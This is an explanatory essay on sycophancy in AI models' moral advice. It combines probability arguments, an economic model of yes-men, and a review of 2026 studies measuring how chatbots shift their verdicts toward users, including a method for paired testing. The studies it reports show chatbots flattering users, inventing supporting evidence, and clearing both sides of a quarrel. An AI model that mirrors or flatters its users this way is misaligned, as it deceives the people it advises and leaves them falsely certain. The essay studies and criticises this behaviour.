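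The formulas also leave out misunderstanding. If the sister mentions her brother's opinion, the assistant may take it for hers and contradict her by mirroring him. If such mistakes produce a disagreement 2% of the time, whether or not she is right, the ratio for disagreement falls only from 4 to 3.7 for an assistant that never mirrors. It falls to 2.5 for one that mirrors nine times in ten, and to about 1.3 for one that mirrors 99 times in 100, because accidental disagreements then outnumber real ones. An objection from an assistant that mirrors heavily still deserves attention, but the sister should first check that it understood her question.

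### Not knowing whether the judge follows

Few askers know an assistant's mirroring rate. Suppose the sister thinks the assistant is equally likely to mirror always or never. If her view is true, the probability of agreement is the average of 100% and 80%, or 90%. If her view is false, it is the average of 100% and 20%, or 60%. The ratio is 1.5, the same as for an assistant that she knows mirrors half the time, because only her average estimate of the mirroring rate matters for a single verdict. Her doubt therefore weakens the verdict as evidence even if the assistant never mirrors.

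The two situations differ over several verdicts. If she knows that an assistant mirrors her half the time, its agreement has a ratio of 1.5 on each new question. If she is unsure whether it always or never mirrors, each answer also tells her something about the assistant. One disagreement proves that it never mirrors, so each of its earlier agreements had a ratio of 4. If it instead agrees with her on five separate questions, each of which she was 60% sure about, the chance that it always mirrors rises from 50% to about 95%, and its agreement on a sixth question has a ratio of only about 1.03.

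Learning about the assistant during the conversation only partly protects an asker. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. The user starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question of fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and gives an opinion in each round. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With a set probability, much like the mirroring rate, it says whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it honestly reports one piece chosen at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false.

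When the user assumed the chatbot was impartial, this almost never happened if it really was impartial. It happened significantly more often when the chatbot flattered one time in ten, and in half the conversations when it always flattered. The user's final belief then depended on the opinion she happened to voice first.

The researchers then told the user everything about how the chatbot worked except how often it flattered, which she had to infer along with the answer to her question. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of flattery was between 10% and 50%. It declined at rates of 60% and above, because the user could soon tell that the chatbot was flattering her. A chatbot that flattered only some of the time was therefore riskier for a well-informed user, since its honest reports gave her a reason to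 keep listening. Requiring the chatbot to report only true evidence did not remove the problem, because it could still choose which truths to report.

These users are ideal reasoners in a simulation about facts, so the percentages don't apply to people asking about their mothers. Chandra and colleagues treat the simulated users as an upper limit on how well real users could protect themselves. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others were happy to accept it.

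### Taking an echo for a second opinion

A mirrored verdict does harm only when the asker treats it as independent. Suppose the sister tells three assistants what she thinks, all three mirror her, and she gives each agreement the ratio of 4 that an independent judge would deserve. Her confidence rises from 60% to 86%, then to 96%, then to 99%, though she has learned nothing about whether the move is right. Among 100 people in her position, 40 would still be wrong while being 99% sure they were right.

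She would also be much harder to correct. If her family doctor, whose judgement has a ratio of 4, had disagreed with her at the start, her confidence would have fallen from 60% to 27% and she would probably have stopped. After the three echoes, the same disagreement would lower it only from 99% to 96%.

A related mistake is to ask one assistant the same question three times and count the answers as separate evidence. Even if the assistant never mirrors, three matching answers mostly repeat one judgement, so their combined ratio is about 4, not 64. Repetition can help somewhat if the assistant mirrors at random. If it mirrors half the time and its independent judgement stays the same, three agreements in a row have a combined ratio of 2.75, because an assistant that disagreed would have had three chances to show it. That would raise the sister's confidence from 60% to about 80%. If mirroring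 depends on the question or how she words it, asking again in the same words doesn't give her any more evidence.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a similar result for examples instead of verdicts. Their user picks a hypothesis, with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and shares it with a chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example generated as if that hypothesis were true, and the user treats the example as independent evidence. Averaged over all the hypotheses she might pick and all the examples she might receive, the reply leaves her confidence in each hypothesis unchanged, so a large group of such users gets no closer to the truth. But a user who keeps receiving examples that fit her hypothesis grows steadily more confident in it. This happens even though she reasons correctly, because she starts from a false assumption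 about where the examples come from.

They tested this on 557 people with a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, gave them further sequences. For some participants, the chatbot had no special instructions about which sequences to choose. For others, it was told to confirm their guess, to contradict it, or to read from a list of random even numbers regardless of their guess.

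Only 5.9% of those using the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence rose by 5.4 points in the first group and fell by 56.8 points in the second. People using a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses had similar results to the ordinary chatbot group, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

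Some of the comparisons are less clear. The discovery rate was 8.4% when people's guesses were confirmed and 14.1% when they were contradicted, a difference that could have been due to chance. More people in the random-number group also left without giving a final confidence rating, 16.1% compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Batista and Griffiths add that the puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, and that people's views on social or political matters might be harder or easier to shift. Participants in the puzzle needed the missing numbers to see that their guess was too narrow, while in a moral question the missing item may be an objection.

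### Why rewarding agreement makes reports uninformative

Economists have also studied judges who follow the asker. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) examined firms in which a supervisor evaluates a worker's reports by personal opinion rather than an objective measure. He found that workers have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion, and that this incentive comes from the firm's attempt to make them work hard.

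*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for a design setting. A worker can investigate it, and his estimate gets more accurate the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so she can only pay the worker for coming close to her estimate.

This works fairly well while the worker knows nothing about what the boss thinks. Both estimates tend towards the truth, so his best way of matching hers is to investigate carefully and report what he finds. Once he can learn something about her estimate, he earns more by shifting his report towards it. If he learns it exactly, he earns the most by repeating it, whatever he found. She then learns nothing from his report.

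Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. The pressure to conform hurts the firm even when workers don't mind financial risk. It also tends to concentrate decisions at the top, presumably because subordinates who repeat their superiors' beliefs are less worth consulting.

Training on human approval closely resembles Prendergast's model in several ways. Like the boss, a person rating a moral answer can compare it only with their own opinion. And users often state their opinion in the question. Prendergast's worker has to work to find out what the boss thinks, but the sister tells the assistant what she thinks in her first message.

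The parallel is weaker in other respects. A worker responds to pay by choosing what to report, whereas training adjusts a model until it tends to produce answers like those raters approved. The person who rates an answer during training also may not be the person who later asks. If raters reward answers that match their own moral opinions, and nothing in the questions reveals those opinions, the model will tend towards the raters' typical view, which could be wrong but would not change with the asker. Mirroring develops when the questions reveal the asker's view and the raters favour answers that agree with it, either because they are the askers or because agreement seems kind or sensible.

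Economists also dispute how general Prendergast's result is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a firm can get both hard work and truthful reports if it designs the contract well. On their account, incentive pay produces yes-men when it rewards agreement, so the firm can fix the problem by changing how it sets the reward. For moral verdicts, a developer would similarly need a training signal that doesn't reward an answer for moving towards the opinion of the person judging it.

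*Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses don't behave as the model predicts. A boss who wanted honest estimates would hide her own until the reports were in, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Someone who asks an assistant about her mother has less reason to reveal her opinion. She can describe the falls, the dementia and her mother's wishes as neutrally as possible and withhold it until she has the verdict, although her choice of details may still give it away.

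## When a verdict may properly differ from one asker to another

In the siblings' case the facts are the same, so only their opinions could explain the two verdicts. In ordinary questions the facts rarely match so exactly, and a sensible human adviser may tell one person to go ahead and another, who seems to be asking the same thing, to stop. Different verdicts are therefore not always a fault, and someone who notices them needs a way to tell whether the answer changed for a good reason.

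Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, hold that a model's moral judgement should change in response to harm to the people involved, violations of their rights and new constraints on what anyone can do. It should not change with the user's preferred conclusion, the user's identity, small talk or the order of the arguments. In their example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee learns on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. One should normally keep such a promise, but not in this case, and a model that ignored the emergency would be too rigid.

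Identity is the doubtful item on the list, because who the asker is can determine what they owe other people. A parent or someone who has made a promise, for example, has obligations that others don't.

### Sorting the differences

When two people ask an assistant about what looks like the same act and get different verdicts, four steps will usually show whether the difference is defensible.

1. Compare the questions. One person may have asked whether the act is right, and the other what a particular religion or code says about it. The answers to those questions can differ without conflict.
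2. List everything else that differed in what the two people told the assistant, leaving out what each of them thinks the verdict should be.
3. Take each item on the list and imagine that the asker held the opposite opinion about the verdict. If the item would still be a reason for or against the act, it is a proper ground for a different answer.
4. Ask whether the proper grounds are weighty enough to reverse the verdict. If they aren't, or if the list is empty, what remains is the asker's opinion or some accident of wording, and neither justifies a different answer.

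The most common good reason for a verdict to differ is probably that the facts differ. A woman who has fallen ten times is in more danger at home than one who has fallen twice. The asker's own wishes and limits are also facts when the act affects them. If the sister can't go on driving to her mother's house every night, that is a reason for the move, and it would be just as good a reason if her brother mentioned it. Her belief that the move is right isn't itself a reason for it, because it doesn't change her mother's situation.

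Roles and promises give reasons to some people and not to others. A doctor may have to keep quiet about an illness that a neighbour would be free to mention.

Conventions change what an act means. Keeping one's shoes on indoors is an insult in some homes and normal in others, so a single principle against insulting one's hosts leads to different advice in different places. Local approval alone doesn't justify a different verdict, because a cruel practice hurts its victims just as much where most people think it is fine.

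A conditional question is about what a standard implies. Someone who writes "given that I keep the Sabbath, may I drive to see my mother on Saturday?" wants to know what her religion allows. Many Orthodox Jewish authorities forbid driving on the Sabbath unless a life is at risk, and an assistant can report this without judging whether driving on Saturday is wrong. An atheist asking on a friend's behalf should get the same answer. The assistant gives a moral verdict only if it drops the condition and tells the asker that the drive would be wrong.

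A conditional answer can also depend improperly on the asker's opinion. If she adds that surely a short drive is allowed, and the assistant then agrees because she said so, it is applying her opinion of the standard instead of the standard itself.

Conscience complicates step 2. Some traditions hold that people do wrong when they act against their conscience, even if it is mistaken. On that view, the brother's opinion affects whether he would act well by helping with the move, but it doesn't settle whether his mother ought to move, which is what he asked.

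### Two cases

Suppose the brother promised his mother last year that he would never put her in a home against her will, and the sister promised nothing. Each asks whether it would be wrong for them to arrange the move now. The assistant tells him it would be and tells her it wouldn't. Both verdicts can be correct, because only his act would break a promise. The promise is a proper ground for different verdicts because it would still count against his arranging the move even if he came to share his sister's opinion.

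The promise can't justify giving the brother and sister opposite answers about whether their mother should move at all. For that question, the promise is one more fact about what she was relying on, and it matters equally whichever of them asks.

In the second case, two teachers ask whether they may keep an expensive pen from a pupil's parents. The first works where families give every teacher a present at the end of the year, and thinks keeping it is fine. The second works where no families do, and thinks it would be wrong. The assistant agrees with both and cites local custom. Custom passes step 3, since the same pen is a thank-you present in one school and looks like a bid for better marks in the other. It probably has enough weight to pass step 4 too, unless the parents at the first school had asked about their child's marks the week before.

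That shows only that custom could justify the difference. If the first teacher had called the custom corrupt and said she ought to return the pen, the assistant might have agreed with that too, citing fairness to pupils whose parents can't afford presents. Tennant and colleagues warn that a model can give plausible reasons for one verdict when it would have defended the opposite just as easily. The sorting can show that a difference has no good justification. When there is a good justification, the only way to tell whether it affected the answer is to change the stated opinion and ask again.

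### The asker's opinion as evidence

A critic could object that step 4 dismisses the asker's opinion too quickly. The sister has known her mother all her life. If she is right seven times in ten on questions like this, her opinion that the move is right is some evidence that it is, and a doctor who heard it could reasonably take it into account. A perfectly rational judge would therefore shift towards each asker's view, and its verdicts would sometimes differ between askers for that reason alone.

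In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) accept that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, and try to separate doing so from flattery. They asked language models to estimate probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. The three tasks were to judge whether actions in short stories were moral, to predict how conversations would end, and to predict what different cultures would find acceptable.

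If a model treated an opinion purely as evidence, it should shift its answer about as far toward a third party's opinion as toward the user's. Across the three tasks combined, the models generally shifted further for the user, but by very different amounts. At least four-fifths of the total shift in GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, appeared when the opinion came from a third party, while none of the shift in Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B did.

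The comparison is imperfect. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning a third party's opinion may hint that the user shares it. In real conversations, the user often knows more about the case than a stranger, so it could be reasonable for the verdict to shift somewhat more toward the user's view.

A more recent study, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), makes a stronger case that models treat the user's word as evidence, at least on factual questions. It gave models multiple-choice questions they could otherwise answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The four main models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. Telling them that only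 an independent grader would see the answer made little difference.

On this account, a sycophantic model gives an unsupported assertion too much weight as evidence. The account may not extend to moral questions, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism leads models to validate users' moral views. They also leave open how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves, and they think this depends on the stakes and on the role people want the system to play.

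The objection is right that the asker's opinion deserves some weight. But the asker has already given it that weight before reading the reply.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Suppose an asker who is correct on 70% of moral questions of a certain kind believes that an act is right. An assistant judges the act to be wrong. Its independent judgement is correct 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the asker's. In 100 cases where the asker believes the act is right, it is right in 70 and wrong in 30. The assistant judges it to be wrong in 14 of the 70 and 24 of the 30. The act is right in 14 of the 38 cases where they disagree, so the chance that it is right is about 37%.

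Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a general rule for this kind of pooling. If one person gives a claim probability p and another gives it probability q, both should move to

pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Here p is 0.7 and q is 0.2, since an assistant that is 80% confident the act is wrong gives it a 20% chance of being right. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, cite a proof by Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. So using the rule twice on the same opinion adds the same evidence twice.

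An asker can easily count her own opinion twice by accident. Suppose the assistant takes her opinion into account, as the objection recommends, and reports a 37% chance that the act is right. She mistakes this for an independent opinion and combines it with her own 70%. The result is about 58%, so she keeps her view although the evidence favours the other side. If she did this every time, she would never change her mind, and she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. If she used the assistant's figure without adding her own opinion again, she would be right in 80.

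An asker who counts her own view twice can also go wrong when the assistant agrees with her. If both judge the act to be right, the pooled chance that it is right is 90%, but adding her view again raises it to almost 96%. Suppose the sister would sell her mother's house only if she were at least 95% sure that the move was right. She would not sell without advice or with the correct figure of 90%, but she would with the inflated figure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds more generally that an informative AI signal can't make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse, but can worsen decisions when people treat overlapping information as independent.

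Easwaran and colleagues also describe a case in which one person should adopt another's figure outright. Two people share everything they know, and then one of them gathers more evidence and reaches a new figure. The other should accept it, because it already takes into account everything he knows. An asker could likewise adopt a pooling assistant's figure of 37%, but she would need to know that the assistant had counted her opinion and trust that it had given that opinion the right weight.

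### When the asker is the better judge

With the two accuracies reversed, the asker is right 80% of the time and the assistant 70%. If they agree that the act is right, the pooled chance that it is right is 90%. If the assistant's independent judgement is that the act is wrong, the pooled chance that it is right is still 63%. A rational assistant that knows the asker's view will therefore always side with her, even if it has no wish to flatter her. Like the followers in Goldman's proof, it agrees just as readily when she is wrong, so its yes-or-no verdict is worthless to her.

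Economists call a similar pattern an information cascade. In an example from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue and can see the earlier choices. If Ann and Bob both have favourable clues and adopt, Carol does best to adopt too, even if her own clue is unfavourable. The people after her therefore can't infer her clue from her choice. Similarly, when an assistant defers to a better judge, people can't infer its own assessment from its verdict.

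The assistant's stated confidence still carries information. An asker who knows how it pools opinions can tell that 90% means its independent judgement agreed with hers, and that 63% means it disagreed. In 100 cases, they would agree in 62, and she would be right in 56 of those. They would disagree in the other 38, and she would be right in 24 of them. Learning that it disagreed would not change her mind, but she might decide to wait or ask someone else.

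An asker who doesn't know about the pooling will misread the same figure. She is 80% confident that the act is right, and she takes the assistant's figure of 63% as mild support. Pooling the two raises her confidence to 87%, even though the assistant's independent judgement was that the act is wrong.

### Reporting the independent judgement separately

The assistant can solve these problems by reporting what it would conclude from the facts alone, separately from any combined figure. The asker can then combine that conclusion with her own opinion and count her opinion only once. She is also better placed to choose the weights, because she knows whether she has thought about the question for a year or for ten minutes. An assistant that is told only "I think the move is right" would have to guess.

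Some empirical evidence supports keeping the judgements apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining judgements people and an AI made independently worked better than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. It considers two possible explanations: that people use the advice too little, and that they can't tell good advice from bad. An asker who adds her own view to a pooled answer would fit the first explanation, because she gives the assistant's judgement too little weight.

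Separate reporting also avoids a drawback of training models to resist their users. Shapira and colleagues compared two Anthropic models on a set of questions in which half the suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. The model that resisted users better was also much less likely to accept good corrections. A model that judged moral questions in the same way might ignore the brother's promise along with his opinion, whereas separate reporting asks it to set aside only the opinion.

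A model may fail to set aside the asker's opinion after reading it. It would be safer to have a second copy of the model judge the question with that opinion removed, though the facts the asker chose to include would still influence the verdict.

Separate reporting doesn't remove the moral assumptions that assistants share with their users, and agreement that rests only on those assumptions adds no evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends planning a beach day in Southern California who all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time and haven't seen a forecast. If they combined their three 80% estimates as independent evidence, they would be more than 98% sure of sunshine, but they should remain at 80%.

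### If moral truth depends on the asker's standards

A relativist would question this sorting. On one version of moral relativism, a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of the person considering it. If the sister's standards put safety first and the brother's put a person's own wishes first, it may be true for her and false for him that their mother should move. The assistant's verdicts to the two of them would then not contradict each other, and both could be right.

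An asker could then learn something from a verdict that follows her standards. Suppose the assistant worked out what the sister's standards imply and was right eight times in ten, whether or not they favored the move. A verdict in favor would have a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that the move is right by her standards.

An assistant that follows her stated opinion doesn't check it against her standards. She may have formed that opinion when she was frightened, on the night of the second fall. Her standards, as she would describe them on a calmer day, may let adults who understand a risk choose to take it. By those standards, the move may be wrong for as long as her mother understands the danger. The assistant would repeat her opinion whether or not her standards supported it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 even if relativism is true.

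A relativist could reply that the opinion itself, however hasty, makes the verdict true. But then the sister can't be mistaken, and she has no reason to ask anyone. Other relativists tie moral truth to the standards of a whole society. The siblings grew up in the same society, so under that view their opposite verdicts can't both be true.

The version that helps the assistant most therefore makes every moral question conditional on the asker's standards. An assistant could be very good at answering such questions, and developers who design advisers to apply the user's own values would want them to be. Its answer might even surprise an asker who hadn't noticed what her principles implied.

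This would give it the kind of expertise an accountant has in tax law, which doesn't extend to whether the tax is fair. If the sister began to doubt that safety should come first, the assistant could only report her own standards back to her, with no authority on whether they were right. If she forwarded its verdict to her brother, he would learn what follows from her standards but not what he should do by his own.

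## How to test a model for audience dependence, and what tests have found

To test a model for audience dependence, a tester checks whether its moral verdicts change with the asker's stated view. The tester doesn't need to know which verdicts are correct. Several research groups ran such tests in 2026. Some found almost no effect, while others found that models changed or withheld nearly half of certain verdicts. The results differed partly because the groups measured different things.

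### Running a paired test

In a paired query, the tester gives a model the same case twice, once posing as an asker who favours the action and once as an asker who opposes it. A full test has five steps.

1. Choose cases on which reasonable people disagree. A model may hold firm when someone defends fraud and still give way on care homes, so easy cases can make it look more independent than it is.
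2. Describe each case once, as neutrally as possible, and end with a question that has a yes-or-no answer, such as "Would it be right to move her?" Use the same wording in every version.
3. Make three versions by adding "I think it would be right", "I think it would be wrong" or nothing. The added sentence must not contain a reason or a fact, because either could properly change the verdict.
4. Put each version to the model several times, each time in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off. Differences between answers to identical wording show how much the verdict varies by chance.
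5. Record each answer as yes, no or no clear verdict, and note whether each change went towards the asker's view or away from it. Whoever sorts the answers should not know which view the asker stated.

### From yes-rates to a mirroring rate

Suppose a tester runs 100 cases, and the model approves of the action in 62 of them when the asker favours it and in 48 when the asker opposes it. The difference of 14 percentage points gives an estimate of about 0.14 for the mirroring rate, s.

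This works because the model's independent judgement always agrees with one of the two askers already. Their verdicts differ only if the model mirrors the other one, which it does at rate s. In symbols, if the model would independently approve of a share q of the actions, its yes-rates are

s + (1 − s)q for askers in favour, and (1 − s)q for askers against.

Subtracting one from the other leaves s.

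The version with no stated view can be used to check whether s is the same for both kinds of asker. If s is 0.14 for both, the model should approve of about 56 actions when nobody states a view, since 0.48 ÷ 0.86 is 0.56. Suppose it approves of only 50. Askers in favour then turned 12 of its 50 disapprovals into approvals (24%), while askers against turned only 2 of its 50 approvals into disapprovals (4%). Askers in favour therefore learn less from this model's approval than askers against learn from its disapproval.

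An estimate from 100 cases is rough. If the tester treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the 95% interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95 out of 100 such tests) runs from about 0 to 28 points. For an assistant whose independent judgement is right 80% of the time, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 at the bottom of that range and 2 at the top. About 750 cases would narrow the interval to 5 points either side of the estimate.

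The tester can get a more precise estimate from the same 100 cases by comparing the two verdicts on each one. If 14 verdicts changed towards the asker and none away, the interval is about 7 to 21 points. If 20 changed towards the asker and 6 away, the estimate is still 14, but the interval is about 4 to 24. The 6 changes away from the asker may be chance, or the model may sometimes push back against a stated view. A tester who reported only that 26 verdicts changed would make mirroring look almost twice as common as it is.

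A model could also get a low s by ignoring everything the asker says. To rule this out, the tester needs one more version that changes a relevant fact, such as ten falls last winter instead of two. A good judge changes some of its verdicts when the fact differs and few or none when only the asker's opinion differs.

### When the asker states a view in conversation

Tennant and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5.4-pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, each with one reason for the proposed action and one against. They varied the user's view, the order of the reasons, the number of messages and what the user added later, producing 48,000 simulated conversations.

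The researchers brought in the user's view by scripting the model's first reply as a question about what the user thought they should do. The simulated user answered either that they should do it or that they shouldn't. Each conversation ended with the user asking what to do, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the final advice on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). On a sample of answers, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

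GPT-5.4-pro and both Gemini models moved towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average (2% to 6.5% of the scale). The Gemini models moved most, although most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. On the AI-agent dilemmas, it seemed to move away from the view of users who opposed the action, but this could have been chance.

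These percentages measure the average size of the shift, not how often the model mirrored the user. A shift of 0.13 is about half of one step on the scale. It could come from about one case in twelve moving by 1.5 points, which would reverse the advice in most of those cases, or from half the cases moving by a single step, which would reverse hardly any. Shifts on individual cases did reach 1.5 points, or 75% of the scale. The researchers ran each exact version only once, so chance may account for some of the largest shifts, although they used the least random setting. The averages also compare each user with a user who stated no view. The gap between two users with opposite views is roughly twice as large.

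The users' views affected the models' reasoning as well as their advice. Another automated check flagged language that helped users justify what they already wanted to do. Such language was more common when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro told an artist who was considering an ordinary job to think of the job as a patron. The check also flagged some replies to users who had stated no view, so stated views don't fully explain the pattern. Even so, an asker who distrusts the verdicts and reads only for the arguments can still be affected, because the choice of arguments can also follow the asker's views.

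Irrelevant details of presentation also mattered. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and spreading the same reasons over two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2% to 6.5% effect of the user's view, because they count reversals in both directions, whereas that effect is a net movement. In the researchers' statistical models, which put both effects on the same scale, order mattered far more than the user's view for Claude, about as much for GPT-5.4-pro, and less for the two Gemini models.

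The models gave more weight to whichever reason came last, but reliably only when the reasons arrived in separate messages. Testers and askers can therefore avoid most of the problem by putting the whole case in one message. If the sister describes her mother's wishes first and mentions the falls two messages later, she may tilt the answer towards the move without saying what she thinks.

### The price of resisting the asker

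Claude's steadiness may have a drawback. Tennant and colleagues also had the simulated user introduce a new constraint, such as a deadline, that weighed against the model's previous advice. On everyday dilemmas, the models moved by as much as 0.66 points, but Claude moved by no more than 0.40. On the AI-agent dilemmas, Claude moved by only 0.15 when the constraint favoured the action, and by more when it weighed against acting. If a model resists users' opinions partly because it is less responsive to reasons in general, it is a worse adviser than its score for the user's view suggests.

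Whether this was a fault depends on how good the new reasons were. In one conversation, a guest asked whether to expose a resort that exploited local people. After learning that armed guards searched everyone who left, the guest suggested dropping the idea. Claude told the guest to stay safe, memorise the details and report the resort from home. It took the danger into account and kept its verdict, which seems reasonable, although its rating on a scale from "don't" to "do" would barely change. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the new constraints and rated all the advice, so the test may have favoured the Gemini models. Replacing the constraints with new people whom the action would affect made little difference to Claude's responses.

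### How firmly the asker speaks

Tennant and colleagues always stated the user's view in the same mild form. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, varied how certain the user sounded. One of their three sets of questions came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers gave six models 500 of these posts, each with an added sentence implying that the writer was or was not in the wrong. The sentence ranged from a tentative "maybe" to complete certainty, and the model had to give a one-word verdict.

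Their score compares how often the model blames the writer when the sentence suggests blame with how often it does so when the sentence suggests the opposite. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the first rate to the second, so a model that ignores the sentence scores 0. On the forum posts, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which means it was about 3.3 times as likely to blame the writer when the sentence suggested blame as when it suggested the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, 0.13, which means it was about 1.35 times as likely.

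Calculating a mirroring rate requires the two underlying rates, not just their ratio. Sonnet's ratio would fit a model that blamed the writer 62% of the time after one sentence and 46% after the other, which gives an s of 0.16. It would also fit rates of 13.5% and 10%, which give an s of only 0.035. Someone choosing between models should therefore ask for the rates themselves.

The models generally followed the user more when the user sounded more certain. The effect was most consistent for sentences phrased as commands. Mistral's score on the forum posts rose from 0.27 for a tentative command to 0.64 for a confident one. But on a set of debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the user's view, and did so most when the user sounded sure. So a model doesn't have one fixed mirroring rate, and a test that uses only mild opinions may underestimate how far it will follow someone who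 sounds certain.

Both studies included Claude Opus 4.6. It showed no significant shift in Tennant and colleagues' conversations, but it leaned towards the user on Bhalla and Gligorić's forum posts, as did the other five models. A likely reason for the difference is that Bhalla and Gligorić allowed only a one-word answer with no reasoning, although the two studies also used different cases. People who ask an assistant for moral advice normally get a full answer, so the conversational result is more relevant to them.

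### Following good and bad pressure alike

Mirroring would do less harm if models followed people mainly when those people were right. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether nine models do this, the most capable being GPT-4o. They used 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with agreed answers), and 1,000 factual questions from two other benchmarks. Each question had two possible answers. They recorded each model's answer, then asked again with a note saying, without giving a reason, that experts or a large majority favoured one of the options.

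On the factual questions, the strongest notes led models to correct a wrong answer 40.2% of the time and to abandon a right one 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was much more selective, at 20.9% and 6.4%. On the moral questions, the averages were 36.8% and 37.1%. If the benchmark's answers are correct, the models followed moral pressure about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. That would make them close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, whose agreement adds no evidence.

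But the moral result has another explanation. Before anyone applied pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time (48.6% for GPT-4o), about the rate expected from guessing. If a model's answers have no connection with the benchmark's, the model can't distinguish a note pointing towards the benchmark's answer from one pointing away from it. The two rates would then be equal even if the model were good at telling sound moral advice from unsound by some other standard.

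Kim and Flanigan also considered the worry that the moral questions were ambiguous. They repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer, and the symmetry remained. This doesn't answer the objection, because their counts imply that even these shared answers matched the benchmark's answer key only about 51% of the time. That is no better than chance, so the fault may lie in the key or in how the researchers converted the questions to a two-option format.

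The study is also only indirect evidence about how models respond to askers' views, because its notes reported the opinions of experts and majorities, not of the person asking. A sensible judge might give an expert's opinion some weight. The models it tested are also older. The study does contribute a scoring method, which is to compare how often a model accepts correct pressure with how often it accepts incorrect pressure. Using this method on moral questions would first require finding cases where the correct answer is beyond serious dispute and models still sometimes get it wrong.

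The researchers also told the models to judge independently of outside consensus. On the moral questions, acceptance of harmful pressure fell from 37.1% to 16.3%, but acceptance of helpful pressure fell almost as much, from 36.8% to 17.2%. As with Claude's resistance to new constraints, giving in to pressure less often doesn't by itself show better judgement.

### Both parties to a quarrel

Askers often reveal their side without stating an opinion, because they are part of the story they are asking about. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models side with whoever tells the story. They collected 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the forum's readers had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the point of view of the person at fault. They then gave both versions to 11 models and asked for a one-word verdict on the narrator.

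On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model. Size did not reliably predict the rate, since a Llama model with about nine times as many parameters scored 67%. The researchers collected these answers between March and September 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

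The 48% isn't a mirroring rate either, because GPT-4o may have changed the facts when it rewrote the stories, and the score doesn't separate the effect of the teller's side from the effect of any changed facts.

The score also can't distinguish taking sides from leniency. A model that ignored who was speaking and found 70% of people not in the wrong, more or less at random, would clear both parties in 49% of quarrels, almost exactly the average in the study. To separate the two, a tester could give the model each version of the story and ask about both people in it. A lenient model would excuse both equally often, while one that takes sides would excuse mainly the writer.

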